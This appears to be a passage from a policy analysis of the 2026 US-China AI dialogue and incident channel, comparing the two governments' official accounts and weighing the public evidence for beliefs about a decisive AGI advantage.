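At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of government talks on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw uncertain promise in the new channels. Officials discussed AI again the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's state news agency called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, carried by China Daily, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

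The three-day September summit brought no major breakthrough, but the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise match closely.

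Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has adopted "super intelligence" as a new name for the whole technology, so his use of it is not evidence that Washington expects machines far better than people at everything. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text kept the old one.

Washington stressed the limits of the agreement. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports, and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A Chinese official called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

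In early November Bessent described the dialogue in a speech in New York. The two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent did not commit to slowing AI development. Two months earlier he had said that there would be no day after tomorrow if China won, but he was now planning for regular contact with China.

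Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. New American limits on AI chips already threatened to test the truce between them (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026), and the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). That day Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

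Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither point and quotes only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control.

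The longer Chinese version by 杨 and 王 adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". In that list, the term looks more like the name of an industry than of a machine that could end the rivalry. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

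| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The regular talks, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next meeting by November | AI Dialogue, next meeting in November |
| The channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, November | Trump says the leaders agreed on joint ones | Not mentioned |
| Human control, November | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | All AI stays under human control |
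| Next step, November | Joint guardrails | An action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries |

The differences in the last three rows may come from what each side wanted to publicise, or they could mean that the leaders agreed on less than Trump said. The Chinese wording expresses a wish about all AI, while Bessent described a narrower rule about military decisions that the two countries could in principle check or break. Another summit is due in Florida before the end of 2026.

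### What the talks reveal about an end date

Either government can agree to talk without giving up much, so the agreement is weak evidence of how long it expects the rivalry to last. A government that expected to win permanently in 2029 would still want to avoid an accidental war in 2028, and an incident channel would help with that. It might also use the talks to learn about its rival or to keep the rival calm. None of the steps announced so far limits computing power or lets either side inspect the other's laboratories.

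A major sacrifice would be better evidence of what either government believes. If Washington gave up part of its lead in return for a ten-year Chinese promise, it would presumably expect to be able to punish a violation in the tenth year. If Beijing accepted a US lead for ten years, it would have to believe that the lead would not become decisive in that time. Neither government has made such a concession.

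Some smaller signs point to a long horizon. The two governments plan further meetings and an action plan for their relationship. Qing Yuan calls the governance of AI a long-term project and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, to build trust step by step. That advice makes sense only if there is time for trust to grow. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January 2027. They kept the truce despite its known end date, probably because both expected that they could extend it.

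Neither government has named a year in which it expects ordinary dealings to end. Bessent's "day after tomorrow" is a figure of speech, and the dates in AI Plus are targets for adoption. Nothing in the talks suggests that the two sides have compared forecasts. So, at least in public, they lack the shared last round that backward induction requires. A secret forecast could still lead one government to race.

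### Evidence for the six beliefs

A survey of officials or the records of a government war game would be better evidence than speeches. RAND's policy exercises, described earlier, come closest, but they don't show how many officials in Washington think AGI would favour whoever got it first. Nothing comparable is public about officials in Beijing.

The table rates the public evidence that each government holds the six beliefs that the argument for a last period needs. Evidence is strong if officials have stated a belief plainly and acted on it. It is weak if their words or actions fit both the belief and ordinary competition, or if only one official has expressed the belief. "Absent" means that nothing public points to the belief, though leaders may still hold it. Missing evidence is especially hard to interpret for China, whose government publishes little of its internal debate.

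| Belief | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold brings a decisive advantage | **Weak.** Bessent's warnings and the reasoning that Brookings finds behind the Biden chip controls | **Absent.** The *Qiushi* essay describes a shared danger, with no winner |
| The threshold is near | **Weak.** Officials speak with urgency but give no date | **Absent.** AI Plus has dates only for adoption |
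| Crossing it yields lasting control | **Weak.** Bessent treats a Chinese win as final, but the Action Plan describes an American win in ordinary terms | **Absent.** Qing Yuan fears lasting inequality and proposes aid and training |
| The loser could neither retaliate nor catch up | **Weak if China wins,** since Bessent thinks American defence spending would no longer matter. **Absent if America wins,** since Kratsios fears Chinese copying | **Absent.** Commentators expect self-sufficiency, and China is enlarging its nuclear forces |
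| Holding back lowers one's own chance of winning | **Strong.** Bessent insists on keeping the lead and has made no commitment to slow down | **Weak.** Beijing suspects that calls to slow AI are meant to hold China back |
| The rival reasons the same way | **Weak.** Officials describe China as a competitor trying to win, but Bessent also thinks it wants to talk | **Weak.** Qing Yuan accuses some countries of putting their own security above that of others |
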